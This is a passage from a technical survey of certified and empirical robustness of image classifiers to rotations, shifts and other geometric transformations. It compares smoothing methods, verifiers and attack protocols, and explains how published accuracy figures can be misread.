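They also reduce the error itself by masking the corners of each picture and blurring it slightly before classification. Together, these steps lowered the largest observed error from 18.17 to 0.51 on CIFAR-10 and from 75.69 to 0.91 on ImageNet. A deployed system has to apply the same steps to every picture.

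The interpolation method can decide whether certification succeeds. One test used bicubic interpolation, which uses more neighbouring pixels than bilinear interpolation. With E = 1.84, 68 of 100 pictures from a ten-class subset of ImageNet were certified, but none were with a more cautious E of 2.76.

Sampling can show only that the error stays below E with high probability. Fischer and colleagues therefore subtract a small allowance from p_A and add it to p_B. With their allowance of 0.003, the radius in the cat example would shrink from 23.1° to 22.8°.

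### Certificates for a dataset and for a single picture

Fischer and colleagues offer two guarantees, which differ in how they find E. For a distributional certificate, they measure the error on training pictures and set E to about 1.5 times the largest error. They then use 1,000 pictures to check, with 99.9% confidence, that the bound holds for at least 99% of pictures from the same source. The certificate can therefore be wrong for an unusual picture, however many votes the classifier takes.

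An individual certificate uses a value of E calculated for the picture the system has just received. The system must determine whether this picture has the same label as the unknown original. For pixel noise, if every picture within a distance r of the received one has the same label, and the attacker changed the original by less than r, then the original has that label too. This argument fails for rotations, because rotating the received picture back doesn't restore the original.

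Fischer and colleagues therefore calculate a range for every pixel of the original. Suppose a received pixel has brightness 0.9, and an unknown original pixel v contributed to it with weight 0.4. The other three pixels together contributed between 0 and 0.6, so 0.4v must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. Since no pixel is brighter than 1, v lies between 0.75 and 1. Other received pixels narrow the range further, as does repeating the calculation with the narrower ranges. The program then bounds the interpolation error for all originals that fit these ranges.

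They tested individual certificates on attacked MNIST images. For each image, they ran a worst-of-100 attack on the base network three times and gave the resulting images to the smoothed classifier.

| | Rotation ±10° | Shifts ±1 pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attacked pictures classified correctly | 98% | 71% |
| Share of these with a certificate | 76% | 88% |
| Correct and certified, share of all | 74% | 62% |
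| Time per picture | 46 s | 159 s |

The attack searched for transformations that fool the base network, so the first accuracy row may overstate how well the smoothed classifier resists an attack aimed at it. The certificates don't depend on how the attacker chose the transformation, but the method doesn't yet work for large photographs. On ImageNet, the ranges for the original pixels were so wide that E was about 40, while a usable value would be 2 or less.

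### What the 73% counts

Fischer and colleagues report the following results for distributional certificates on rotations. The last column is the number of random rotations times the number of noisy copies of each.

| Dataset | Base network, unmodified | Correct with a certificate | Radius: 25th percentile | Radius: median | Network runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 97% | 38.2° | 44.9° | 40,000 |
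| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 56% | 6.8° | 25.4° | 2,000,000 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | 84% | 73% | 12.2° | 30.0° | 100,000 |
| ImageNet, full | 32% | 23% | 1.9° | 16.2° | 100,000 |

The 73% counts every correctly classified picture with a certificate, however small its radius, although the paper's summary presents it as provable accuracy for rotations of up to 30°. A quarter of the certified pictures had a radius of about 12° or less, and at least half reached 30°. The share of all pictures certified for the whole ±30° range was therefore between 37% and 55%.

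Both ImageNet results also have a gap in the proof. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Fischer and colleagues bounded the interpolation error over all rotations an attacker could choose. This was too slow for ImageNet, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that this formally limits the certificate to random attacks, although they found similar values with the full method. Ten random angles can miss the one with the largest error, just as a worst-of-10 attack can miss a misclassification. The 73% is therefore not a certified accuracy against every rotation, even for a smaller range.

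### How TSS covers every angle

Li and colleagues divide transformations into two groups. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter. For example, raising the brightness by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3, if the software doesn't cut off values above 1. Blur and contrast changes are also resolvable. For these transformations, TSS votes over random parameters without having to allow for interpolation. On ImageNet, it certified 70.0% of pictures for brightness changes of up to 40%.

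The paper also treats whole-pixel shifts as resolvable if the software fills the empty border with a reflection. This isn't strictly true if the first shift pushes content out of the frame. Shifting the row 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 one pixel to the right and back gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, because the reflection can't restore the lost value. The 50.0% that TSS certified for ImageNet shifts of up to 100 pixels therefore holds only if the software keeps the whole picture.

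Rotation and scaling belong to the other group, which Li and colleagues call differentially resolvable. The pixels change continuously with the parameter, but two transformations don't combine exactly into one. For these, TSS votes over random pixel noise, not over random angles. It covers the range of angles with the following steps:

1. Choose evenly spaced angles α₁, …, α_N across the whole range and rotate the original picture by each.
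2. Calculate an upper bound M on the distance between any rotated picture in the range and the nearest of these N pictures.
3. Take a vote over noisy copies of each of the N pictures, and calculate how much pixel change the vote can withstand.
4. Certify the picture if every vote gives the correct label and the smallest of these radii is larger than M.

In symbols, the last condition is

$$\max_{\alpha}\min_i \lVert T_\alpha(x)-T_{\alpha_i}(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; M \;<\; \min_i \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A^{(i)})-\Phi^{-1}(p_B^{(i)})\bigr).$$

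With noise of σ = 0.5 and a lowest p_A of 0.9, a pixel change of up to 0.64 cannot change the result of the vote. If M is 0.5, which is below this limit, no angle between the tested ones can change the label.

TSS calculates M by stratified sampling, which means sampling at two levels. Between each pair of neighbouring main angles, it rotates the picture by many finer angles and measures how far each result is from the pictures at the two main angles. A proven Lipschitz constant then limits how much these distances can change between the finer angles. In one CIFAR-10 setting, TSS used 556 main angles and about 110,000 finer ones. The finer angles needed no runs of the network, so calculating M took less than two seconds. A single level with the same spacing would have required a separate vote at all 110,000 angles.

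TSS also saves votes by stopping as soon as the radius at an angle exceeds M. If one angle fails the check, the program gives up on the picture. Li and colleagues report these results for 500 pictures per dataset:

| Rotation range | Smoothed classifier, unmodified | Certified | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 99.4% | 97.4% | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 83.2% | 70.6% | 53 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 82.6% | 63.6% | 141 s |
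| ImageNet, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 2,358 s |

Unlike the 73%, these certified shares count only images with a proof for the full range. When Li and colleagues applied the same requirement to Fischer and colleagues' method, it reached 22% on CIFAR-10 for ±30°. On ImageNet it reached 16%, and only against random attacks.

The ImageNet guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy on unmodified pictures. An undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 46.2% for the smoothed classifier. Less noise made the smoothed classifier more accurate but harder to certify. With σ = 0.25, it classified 55.6% correctly, and TSS certified 9.8%. With σ = 1.0, the figures were 32.2% and 20.0%.

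TSS certified 26.8% of ImageNet pictures when the attacker could also change the brightness by up to 20%. Neither paper certifies a rotation combined with a shift, the combination that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. Fischer and colleagues note that the parameters of this combination don't simply add, because rotating a shifted picture also rotates the shift.

The TSS calculation starts from the unmodified picture, so it suits a test set. In a deployed system, it can't establish whether a picture that arrives already rotated has the same label as its original. Fischer and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier version of TSS, and their individual certificates address it.

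### The risk of a false certificate

Yang and colleagues object that smoothing methods "may falsely label an adversarial region as robust", which could make them inadequate for uses such as autonomous driving. This can happen when the sampled votes favor the winning class more than its true probability justifies, which makes the certified radius too large. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees against pixel noise, repeats the objection.

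The tester can choose how small this risk is. According to *LipNeXt*, existing methods typically keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%, and a lower rate requires many more noisy copies. The increase is moderate, however, when the vote is nearly unanimous. For example, showing that p_A is at least 0.99 takes 688 unanimous votes at an error rate of 0.1% and 1,375 at a rate of one in a million.

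An error rate of 0.1% hardly affects a published certified accuracy. In a test of 500 pictures, it produces at most 0.5 false certificates on average, while the choice of test pictures alone gives the 30.4% certified accuracy a standard error of about two percentage points. The error rate matters more in a system that processes a million pictures a day, which could issue up to 1,000 false certificates daily if none of the pictures were robust.

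More votes reduce only the error from counting votes. They don't reduce the risk from pictures that exceed the error bound E in a distributional certificate, or from the ten random angles in the ImageNet experiment. A sound deterministic verifier avoids all these risks, and the network it verifies needs only one run per prediction. For rotations of full-size ImageNet photographs, however, the only guarantees currently available have a small error rate.

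### Cheaper votes and new applications

Much of the recent work on smoothing tries to reduce the computation it needs, mostly for pixel noise. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 noisy copies each takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics card. It trains a second network to predict the result of the vote and uses a separate set of pictures to calibrate the predicted radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) also aims to speed up certification. A faster noise vote would help with rotations too, since the methods of Fischer and colleagues and Li and colleagues both rely on one.

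Other methods extend certification to more kinds of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a network to approximate non-resolvable transformations, and reduces the certified radius to account for the approximation error. *General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies combinations of resolvable transformations with a numerical procedure. *COMMIT* (2024) applies the interpolation-error approach to systems that detect vehicles with a camera and a laser scanner. It covers a vehicle that turns or moves along the road, and bounds the detector's confidence and the accuracy of the box it draws around the vehicle.

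*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies a radar image by taking a vote over a classifier's predictions on artificial views of it from other directions. With the same number of votes, this method was much more accurate under attack than voting over copies with random noise, though these results do not provide a certified guarantee.

*Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) uses smoothing to certify that a program still recognises a hidden watermark after someone rotates, shifts, scales or shears the picture. The classifier votes over random changes to the six coefficients that describe such a transformation, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The theorem does not account for interpolation error. An attacker would submit a picture that has already been interpolated once, so this radius could fail in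 the same way as the uncorrected radii for the 14 CIFAR-10 pictures.

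## Testing defended models without overstating their robustness

A developer can defend a classifier by training it on the worst of several random transformations, or by taking a vote over the trained network's predictions on random transformations of each input. Both defences reuse parts of the worst-of-k attack, so testing them with the same attack can easily overestimate their robustness.

### Training on the worst of ten draws

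In plain augmentation, the network trains on one random transformation of each picture at a time. Engstrom and colleagues made this harder with worst-of-10 training:

1. Draw ten transformations of a training picture uniformly from the range.
2. Run the current network on all ten and compute the loss for each.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower the highest of the ten losses.
4. Use new draws whenever the picture comes up again.

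Each round takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each in ordinary training. If a forward and a backward pass take the same amount of work, that is 5.5 times the work of ordinary training, which fits the reported factor of about six. Training on the worst of the 775 grid points would take almost 400 times the work.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified | One random draw | 775-point grid |
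|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain augmentation | 99.53% | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.48% | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10, plain augmentation | 90.02% | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet, plain augmentation | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |

Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 points on ImageNet compared with plain augmentation. A test with one random draw would have missed most of the CIFAR-10 gain, because the two networks differ by only 1.4 points on that test.

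On ImageNet, plain augmentation improved very little on ordinary training's 31.42% grid accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on unmodified images by ten percentage points. Worst-of-10 training avoided that loss.

### Why a test should not repeat the training search

Engstrom and colleagues ran both worst-of-10 and the grid on their augmented networks, which shows how much the smaller search misses.

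| Network | Worst-of-10 | 775-point grid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 20.13% | 2.80% | 17.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, plain augmentation | 79.92% | 58.90% | 21.0 points |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 47.83% | 31.42% | 16.4 points |
| ImageNet, plain augmentation | 50.62% | 32.90% | 17.7 points |

A tester who relied on worst-of-10 would conclude that a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures fail on the augmented network, when at least two fifths do. Worst-of-10 found 82% as many failing pictures as the grid on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but only 49% as many on the augmented one. On ImageNet, where augmentation had hardly improved robustness, the two shares were similar (76% and 74%).

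Training on random transformations mainly removes failures that are common enough to be drawn. Suppose a model fails on a training picture under 1% of the allowed transformations. If that share stayed the same over 100 passes through the training set, plain augmentation would train on a failing transformation about once, and worst-of-10 training about ten times. If the share were only 0.01%, the chance of training on a failing transformation even once would be about 1% with plain augmentation and 10% with worst-of-10. A worst-of-10 test would also miss this rarer failure 99.9% of the time.

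A tester should use a larger search than training did, and preferably a different kind of search. The grid search used on the worst-of-10 networks meets both conditions, but its results are still upper estimates of robustness because a finer grid can find more failures.

*Alias-Free ViT* shows why the kind of search matters. It tests networks with APS, a design that makes the output independent of whole-pixel cyclic shifts. These networks kept their accuracy on a grid of 169 whole-pixel shifts but lost a little on a grid with half-pixel steps. Even the second grid is an easy test, because the networks give the same output for shifts that differ by whole pixels, so its 169 points amount to only four different tests. According to the paper, accuracy should drop more for other fractions of a pixel.

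Taking more random draws may also help less than using a better search. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* compared three searches over camera roll, for ranges from ±2° to ±30°. GeoRobust, which repeatedly divides the range, produced the lowest survival rate at every range. A gradient attack did no better than random search.

### Voting over random transformations

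Engstrom and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no retraining. The classifier makes several copies of each input, randomly rotates each copy by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the picture size in each direction, and returns the label it predicts most often.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified, single answer | Unmodified, vote | Grid, single answer | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
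| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 98.7% | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| MNIST, worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 93.4% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Voting lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmodified pictures by 12 points, probably because the vote uses only transformed pictures, which that network classifies poorly. The worst-of-10 network classifies them well, and voting improved both of its CIFAR-10 results.

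On MNIST, voting made the ordinary network less robust and slightly lowered the grid accuracy of the worst-of-10 network. A likely reason is that the rotations add up. If an attacker rotates a digit by 30° and the vote rotates it by another 15°, the network receives a digit rotated by 45°, although it trained on rotations of at most 30°.

Results for networks trained on a wider range (±40° and shifts of about 13%) support this explanation. Engstrom and colleagues tested plain augmentation and worst-of-10 training on all three datasets, and in all six cases voting helped more when the network was trained on the wider range. On MNIST, the wider range changed the effect of voting from a loss of about 0.4 points to a gain of about 0.6. The best CIFAR-10 result, 81.5% on the grid, also came from combining worst-of-10 training on the wider range with voting.

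### A worst draw chosen on the wrong network

Fischer and colleagues tested a similar defence, without the corrections that a certificate requires. Their classifier votes over 1,000 random transformations, drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the limit of the attack range. They report these accuracies under a worst-of-100 attack:

| Transformation | Undefended network | Vote |
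|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 26% | 85% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 56% | 76% |
| MNIST, shifts ±4 pixels | 3% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, shifts ±4 pixels | 44% | 79% |

The two columns measure different things. Fischer and colleagues ran the attack on the undefended network, kept the rotation with the highest loss, and then gave the same rotated pictures to both classifiers. The 26% therefore comes from a direct attack, while the 85% comes from a transfer attack, in which the attacker chooses inputs against one model and uses them on another.

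An invented example with four rotations of a cat photograph shows how a transfer attack can miss a failure.

| Rotation | Loss of the undefended network | Its label | Votes for "cat" | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −24° | 0.3 | cat | 46% | **dog** |
| −9° | 0.2 | cat | 81% | cat |
| 12° | 2.4 | **dog** | 78% | cat |
| 27° | 0.6 | cat | 58% | cat |

The transfer attack selects a rotation of 12°, where the undefended network has its highest loss. The network's error there is isolated, so it hardly affects a vote over many angles. The vote fails at −24°, where the network classifies the image correctly but misclassifies many of the further rotations used in the vote. The attack never tests the voting classifier at −24°, so the image counts as robust.

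Each attack tried 100 rotations on the undefended network but only one on the voting classifier, so the voting classifier wasn't tested with a budget of 100.

Fischer and colleagues' direct test of the voting classifier, described in the previous section, suggests that 85% is too high. Rotations changed the label of 14 of 30 CIFAR-10 pictures. With so few pictures, the true share of changed labels could be anywhere from 28% to 66%, and a changed label isn't always an error. But the transfer attack caused errors in only 15% of cases, and most of the rotations in the direct test were within a narrower range than ±30°.

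A direct attack would have been feasible. One vote took 0.95 seconds on CIFAR-10, so a worst-of-100 attack on 1,000 pictures would have taken about 26 hours. Li and colleagues did attack their smoothed classifiers directly, and counted a picture as failed if the classifier misclassified any of its transformed versions.

### Choosing the worst draw when the output is random

Attacking the vote directly creates a new problem, because the same picture can get different labels in different runs. Suppose the vote is taken over 25 random rotations, each with a 70% chance of being labeled "cat", however the attacker rotates the picture. "Cat" then loses its majority in 1.75% of votes. A worst-of-100 attack repeats the vote 100 times and finds at least one such loss 83% of the time, even though no rotation is worse than any other. Even a vote that is right 99.5% of the time at every point on the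 775-point grid would be right at all 775 points only 2% of the time.

The remedy is to choose the worst transformations with one set of votes and score them with another:

1. Draw k transformations from the range and hold a vote on each.
2. Rank them by the strongest rival's share of the votes minus the true label's share.
3. Save the ten worst.
4. Hold a new, larger vote on each saved transformation.
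5. Count the picture as failed if the true label clearly loses any of the new votes.

With 1,000 votes and two competing labels, a loss is "clear" if the rival label gets about 54% of the votes or more. This threshold keeps the risk of any false failure across the ten 1,000-vote tests below 5%. If the first round uses 50 votes for each of 100 transformations, the whole attack takes 15,000 network runs per picture instead of 100,000.

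Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, separate the attack from the scoring in the same way. They study defences that use a random process to try to remove pixel noise from a picture before classifying it, and warn that stopping at the first random failure can exaggerate an attack's success. For one such defence, averaging 50 runs instead of using one run raised accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures from 85.69% to 92.94%. Accuracy under attack fell from 40.20% to 35.29%, so using too few runs can also make a defence look stronger than it is.

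A single wrong prediction from a randomized defense can matter when an attacker can retry. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who submits the same picture repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, a 1% chance of error on each gives a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 attempts. A tester who expects repeated attempts should count a picture as a failure if any attempt causes an error, and report the number of attempts with the result.

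A developer can avoid this problem by using the same random transformations for every prediction. The classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, so the ordinary worst-of-k rule applies. Lucas and colleagues tested this on classifiers that vote over noisy copies of each picture. With about five or more copies, the fixed version was as accurate under a gradient attack as the random one.

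Fixing the randomness also helps check the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers to try this first, because an attack that fails even then is probably faulty. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, fixed the randomness when testing a defence against pixel noise on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 71.9% with new randomness in every run and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed randomness. They regard only the 23.7% as genuine robustness. That figure may be too pessimistic for a system whose randomness an attacker can't predict, but the drop shows how much the defence depends on the attacker not knowing the random draws.

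### Random-transformation defences that failed stronger tests

Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence from 2019, applies a random sequence of changes such as blur, noise, cropping and rotation to several copies of an image and combines the network's predictions. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tuned a defence of this kind to be as robust as possible, then attacked it with pixel noise rather than rotations.

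| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| Standard attack on random defences | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The standard attack averages the gradient of the loss over random transformations. The new attack computes the loss from the network's averaged outputs, which gives steadier gradients, and it also calculates and follows those gradients differently. It lowered accuracy by 64 points more than the standard attack on Imagenette, but by only 4 points more on CIFAR-10.

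Another weakness of the original BaRT evaluation was that its attack relied on small networks to imitate the transformations, because some transformations have no usable gradient. These networks could move image content by at most ten pixels, far too little to imitate cropping in a picture 224 pixels wide. When Sitawarin and colleagues used exact gradients wherever they existed, the accuracy of their copy of BaRT fell from 52% to 25%.

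The scoring rule also affected the measured accuracy. Sitawarin and colleagues measured 85.46% accuracy on Imagenette under AutoAttack when they classified the attacked images again with new random transformations. Accuracy was 77.34% when they counted an image as an error if the classifier got it wrong at least once during the attack.

A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", had similar problems. It combines randomly altered copies of a picture at several resolutions with predictions from several layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that its CIFAR-10 accuracy under pixel noise was 61.8% against AutoAttack but 10.9% against attacks designed for it. They used only 100 test pictures, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

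*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) proposes one such defence, which combines a network's internal features over small shifts of the picture. The paper's tests with pixel attacks don't show how well the defence would resist an attacker who rotates or shifts the picture.

Noisy gradients don't weaken a worst-of-k attack, because it doesn't use gradients. But a mistake in the attack can make a defence look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of their evaluation, in which each stage of the attack measured its noise limit from the previous stage's output, so the total noise could reach ten times the allowed amount. A geometric search can make the same mistake by rotating an already rotated picture by up to another 30°.

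Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked pictures and score them with a separate program. For rotations and shifts, the program needs only the three saved parameters to check the limits and rerun the complete defended classifier.

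## Comparing attacked and certified accuracy on the same images

Saved transformations let a tester replay every failure, but they don't show whether the images that survived the attack are robust. Running a verifier on the same images settles many of these cases. Each image that the network classifies correctly before any transformation then has one of four outcomes.

| | Verifier finds a proof | Verifier finds no proof |
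|---|---|---|
| Attack finds a misclassification | contradiction | broken |
| Attack finds none | certified | undecided |

If both programs are correct and test the same thing, there are no contradictions. Undecided images may or may not be robust, so the number of robust images is at least the certified count and at most the sum of the certified and undecided counts.

### Rebuilding the counts from percentages

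For each experiment, Balunović and colleagues took 100 test images, dropped those the network misclassified without any transformation, and tried 100 random transformations on each of the others. They then ran DeepG, their verifier based on linear bounds, on the same images.

They published the results as percentages of the remaining images, but we can recover the counts. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10°, the attack broke 10.8% and DeepG certified 87.8%. The only total up to 100 that fits both percentages is 74, with 8 images broken and 65 certified. That leaves one undecided. Fischer and colleagues later printed the same 74 and 65, along with 98 and 86 for MNIST rotations of up to 30°. The same method works for nearly all the other experiments. (Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small clothing pictures.)

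| Transformations | Correct | Broken | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 0 | 86 | 12 |
| MNIST, shifts ±2 pixels | 100 | 1 | 77 | 22 |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 100 | 0 | 34 | 66 |
| MNIST, shearing, rotation, scaling, contrast, brightness | 100 | 0 | 72 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, scaling ±20% | 89 | 10 | 63 | 16 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation, contrast, brightness | 84 | 3 | 60 | 21 |
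| Fashion-MNIST, scaling, rotation, shearing | 85 | 3 | 48 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 8 | 65 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation, shearing | 72 | 4 | 39 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 79 | 3 | 43 | 33 |

The counts in the last Fashion-MNIST row are a guess, because no total of 100 or fewer images gives both published percentages, 3.5% and 56.6%. The row uses 3 and 48 out of 85, but 3 and 47 out of 83 would fit about as well.

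For CIFAR-10 rotations, worst-case accuracy on these 100 images is either 65% or 66%. Few published evaluations come that close to the exact value. The three experiments with a single parameter left between 1 and 16 images undecided, meaning neither successfully attacked nor certified, while those with several parameters left between 21 and 66. Extra parameters make both attack and certification harder, and the counts alone don't show which of the two is responsible for the gap.

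### The twelve undecided digits

For MNIST rotations, later work did find out. Other researchers ran their own verifiers on the same network and range, with these results for the 98 correctly classified digits:

| Verifier | Width of each split | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV (intervals) | 0.00025° | 70 | 28 |
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 12 |
| Two lines per bound | 6° | 91 | 7 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0 |
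| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0 |

The third row comes from Batten and colleagues, and Cohen and colleagues measured the others. With 1° splits, both DeepG and Super-DeepG certified all 98 digits, so the twelve undecided digits were robust and the attack had not missed any failures.

The improvement came from the narrower splits. With 6° splits, Super-DeepG certified only 86 digits, even with 1,000 samples and 14,500 mesh cells per split. With 1° splits, it certified all 98 with 10 samples and about 250 cells. For DeepG, the narrower splits raised the time per image from 48 to 211 seconds.

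An undecided group can be misleading. FGV left 28 digits undecided, and making its splits ten times narrower had not certified any more digits. A tester who used only FGV might have suspected that more than a quarter of the digits had hidden failures.

### Standard training and its alternatives

The MNIST network in that experiment was trained on transformed digits and adversarial pixel noise. Balunović and colleagues also tested networks trained with the standard method and five others on shifts of up to 2 pixels in each direction. Some of the attack results are in the opening section, and the certificates add a lower limit on the number of robust images.

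| Training | Correct | Broken | Certified | Undecided | Robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 52 | 12 | 36 | 12 to 48 |
| Random shifts | 99 | 4 | 46 | 49 | 46 to 95 |
| Adversarial noise | 99 | 45 | 20 | 34 | 20 to 54 |
| Provable noise defence | 100 | 51 | 17 | 32 | 17 to 49 |
| Random shifts and adversarial noise | 100 | 1 | 77 | 22 | 77 to 99 |
| Random shifts and provable noise defence | 100 | 6 | 66 | 28 | 66 to 94 |

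The standard network's low certified share mostly reflects real failures, since at least 52 of its 100 images fail. Its 36 undecided images are also more likely to fail than the twelve digits above. In a network that fails this often, some of these images probably have failures too rare for 100 draws to find.

In the last column, the standard network has at most 48 robust images, while the one trained with random shifts and adversarial noise has at least 77. The second network is therefore more robust on these images, regardless of the undecided ones. The network trained with random shifts alone could have as many as 95, so the table doesn't prove that adding adversarial noise improves robustness. With the noise added, the attack broke only three fewer images, but DeepG certified 31 more. Balunović and colleagues added the noise training to make the network easier to certify, which may explain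 much of the difference.

The ranking of networks by certified accuracy can also depend on the verifier. DeepG certified 77 images for the network trained on shifts with adversarial noise and 66 for the one trained on shifts with the provable noise defence. A verifier that used intervals for the transformed images certified 0 and 42, respectively.

### Shrinking the undecided group

The attack should run first because it takes little compute and a single failure is enough to show that an image is not robust. After the verifier has run, the tester can limit further attacks to the images that remain undecided. For 12 such images, 10,000 extra draws per image would take only 120,000 network runs.

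The verifier's results can also guide the search for failures. Suppose a digit is classified correctly under 100 random rotations within ±30°, and the verifier certifies nine of the ten 6° splits but not the one from 12° to 18°. Any failure must then lie in that split, where only about ten of the rotations landed. The tester can draw 100 new rotations there while the verifier divides it into six 1° pieces. If the verifier certifies all but the piece from 15° to 16°, testing that piece every 0.01° takes about 100 more runs, and the verifier can divide it again. Reaching 1° pieces this way takes 16 proof attempts, compared with 60 for using 1° splits across the whole range.

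When the transformation has several parameters, a directed search such as GeoRobust, by Wang and colleagues, can replace the extra random draws. For the proof, the tester can use narrower splits, tighter enclosures or a more precise network verifier. If the verifier returns a counterexample from inside the enclosure, the tester should apply the corresponding parameters to the original image and run the network on the result before counting the counterexample as a failure.

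An image that is still undecided may be:

- robust, with an enclosure that is too loose for a proof;
- not robust, with a failing region too small for the search to find;
- so close to a tie between two labels that rounding errors decide the result;
- unfinished, because the verifier ran out of time or memory.

The tester should report the last case separately, since a longer run or a larger computer might resolve it.

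Some recent methods offer evidence that falls between an attack and a proof. *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) introduces H²V, which tests ImageNet networks, including vision transformers, against geometric transformations. H²V turns a search over several parameters into a search along one line and estimates how fast the network's output can change. It is provably sound only under certain conditions and otherwise relies on rules of thumb, although the paper reports no wrong results on a large set of test problems. Unless a tester has checked that the conditions hold, an image "validated" by H²V belongs in the undecided group, perhaps with a note.

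### What has to match

The two accuracies form a valid interval only if the attack and the certificate answer the same question. Six things have to match:

- The network, including its weights and any processing of the input. Fischer and colleagues masked the corners of each CIFAR-10 image before certification, and DeepG's count fell from 65 to 32.
- The range. Cohen and colleagues certified 98 of 100 MNIST images for shifts of up to 1 pixel, which says little about the 77 that DeepG certified for up to 2 pixels. Descriptions of splits can also mislead. Batten and colleagues describe ten "3-degree sub-problems" for the MNIST rotations, but ten equal pieces of a 60° range are each 6° wide.
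- The padding, meaning whatever fills the empty corners. DeepG and FGV both use black by default.
- The interpolation method, the order of the transformations and the number of times the software interpolates.
- The test images. Yang and colleagues certified 42.3% of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for a combination of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness. This looks like a tie with DeepG's 43%, but DeepG's figure covers only 100 images. On those same images, Yang and colleagues certified 49%.
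- The denominator, which is either all test images or only the correctly classified ones.

Mixing denominators can produce an apparent contradiction. For the CIFAR-10 rotation network, Balunović and colleagues list an attack success of 10.8%, which is a share of the 74 images classified correctly out of 100. The attack therefore succeeded on 8 images, and attacked accuracy on the 100 images is (74 − 8)/100, or 66%. They also list an accuracy of 71.2%, but on a larger test set. Subtracting 10.8% from 71.2% gives an attacked accuracy of 60.4%, which is below the certified accuracy of 65%.

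### One result with three percentages

DeepG's original result for MNIST rotations of up to 30° appears as three different numbers in three papers.

| Source | Certified | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues | 87.8% | 86 of the 98 correctly classified images |
| Yang and colleagues | 86.0% | 86 of all 100 images |
| Fischer and colleagues | 87.01% | 99.1% × 87.8% |

Fischer and colleagues don't explain their figure, but multiplying the network's accuracy by the certified share reproduces it. The same calculation gives their 62.51% for CIFAR-10 (71.2% × 87.8%). The product is a reasonable estimate for the full test set if the 100 images are typical of it, but it shouldn't appear next to an attacked accuracy for just the 100 images.

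Under the definition of certified accuracy in the opening section, the correct figure for these images is 86.0%. Whether the percentage is taken over all images or only the correctly classified ones matters more for a less accurate network. In both the MNIST and CIFAR-10 rotation experiments, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, but that was 86% of all MNIST images and only 65% of all CIFAR-10 images.

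### How much 100 images can show

The three counts are exact for the images tested, but another 100 images would give different counts. For a share q measured on n random images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

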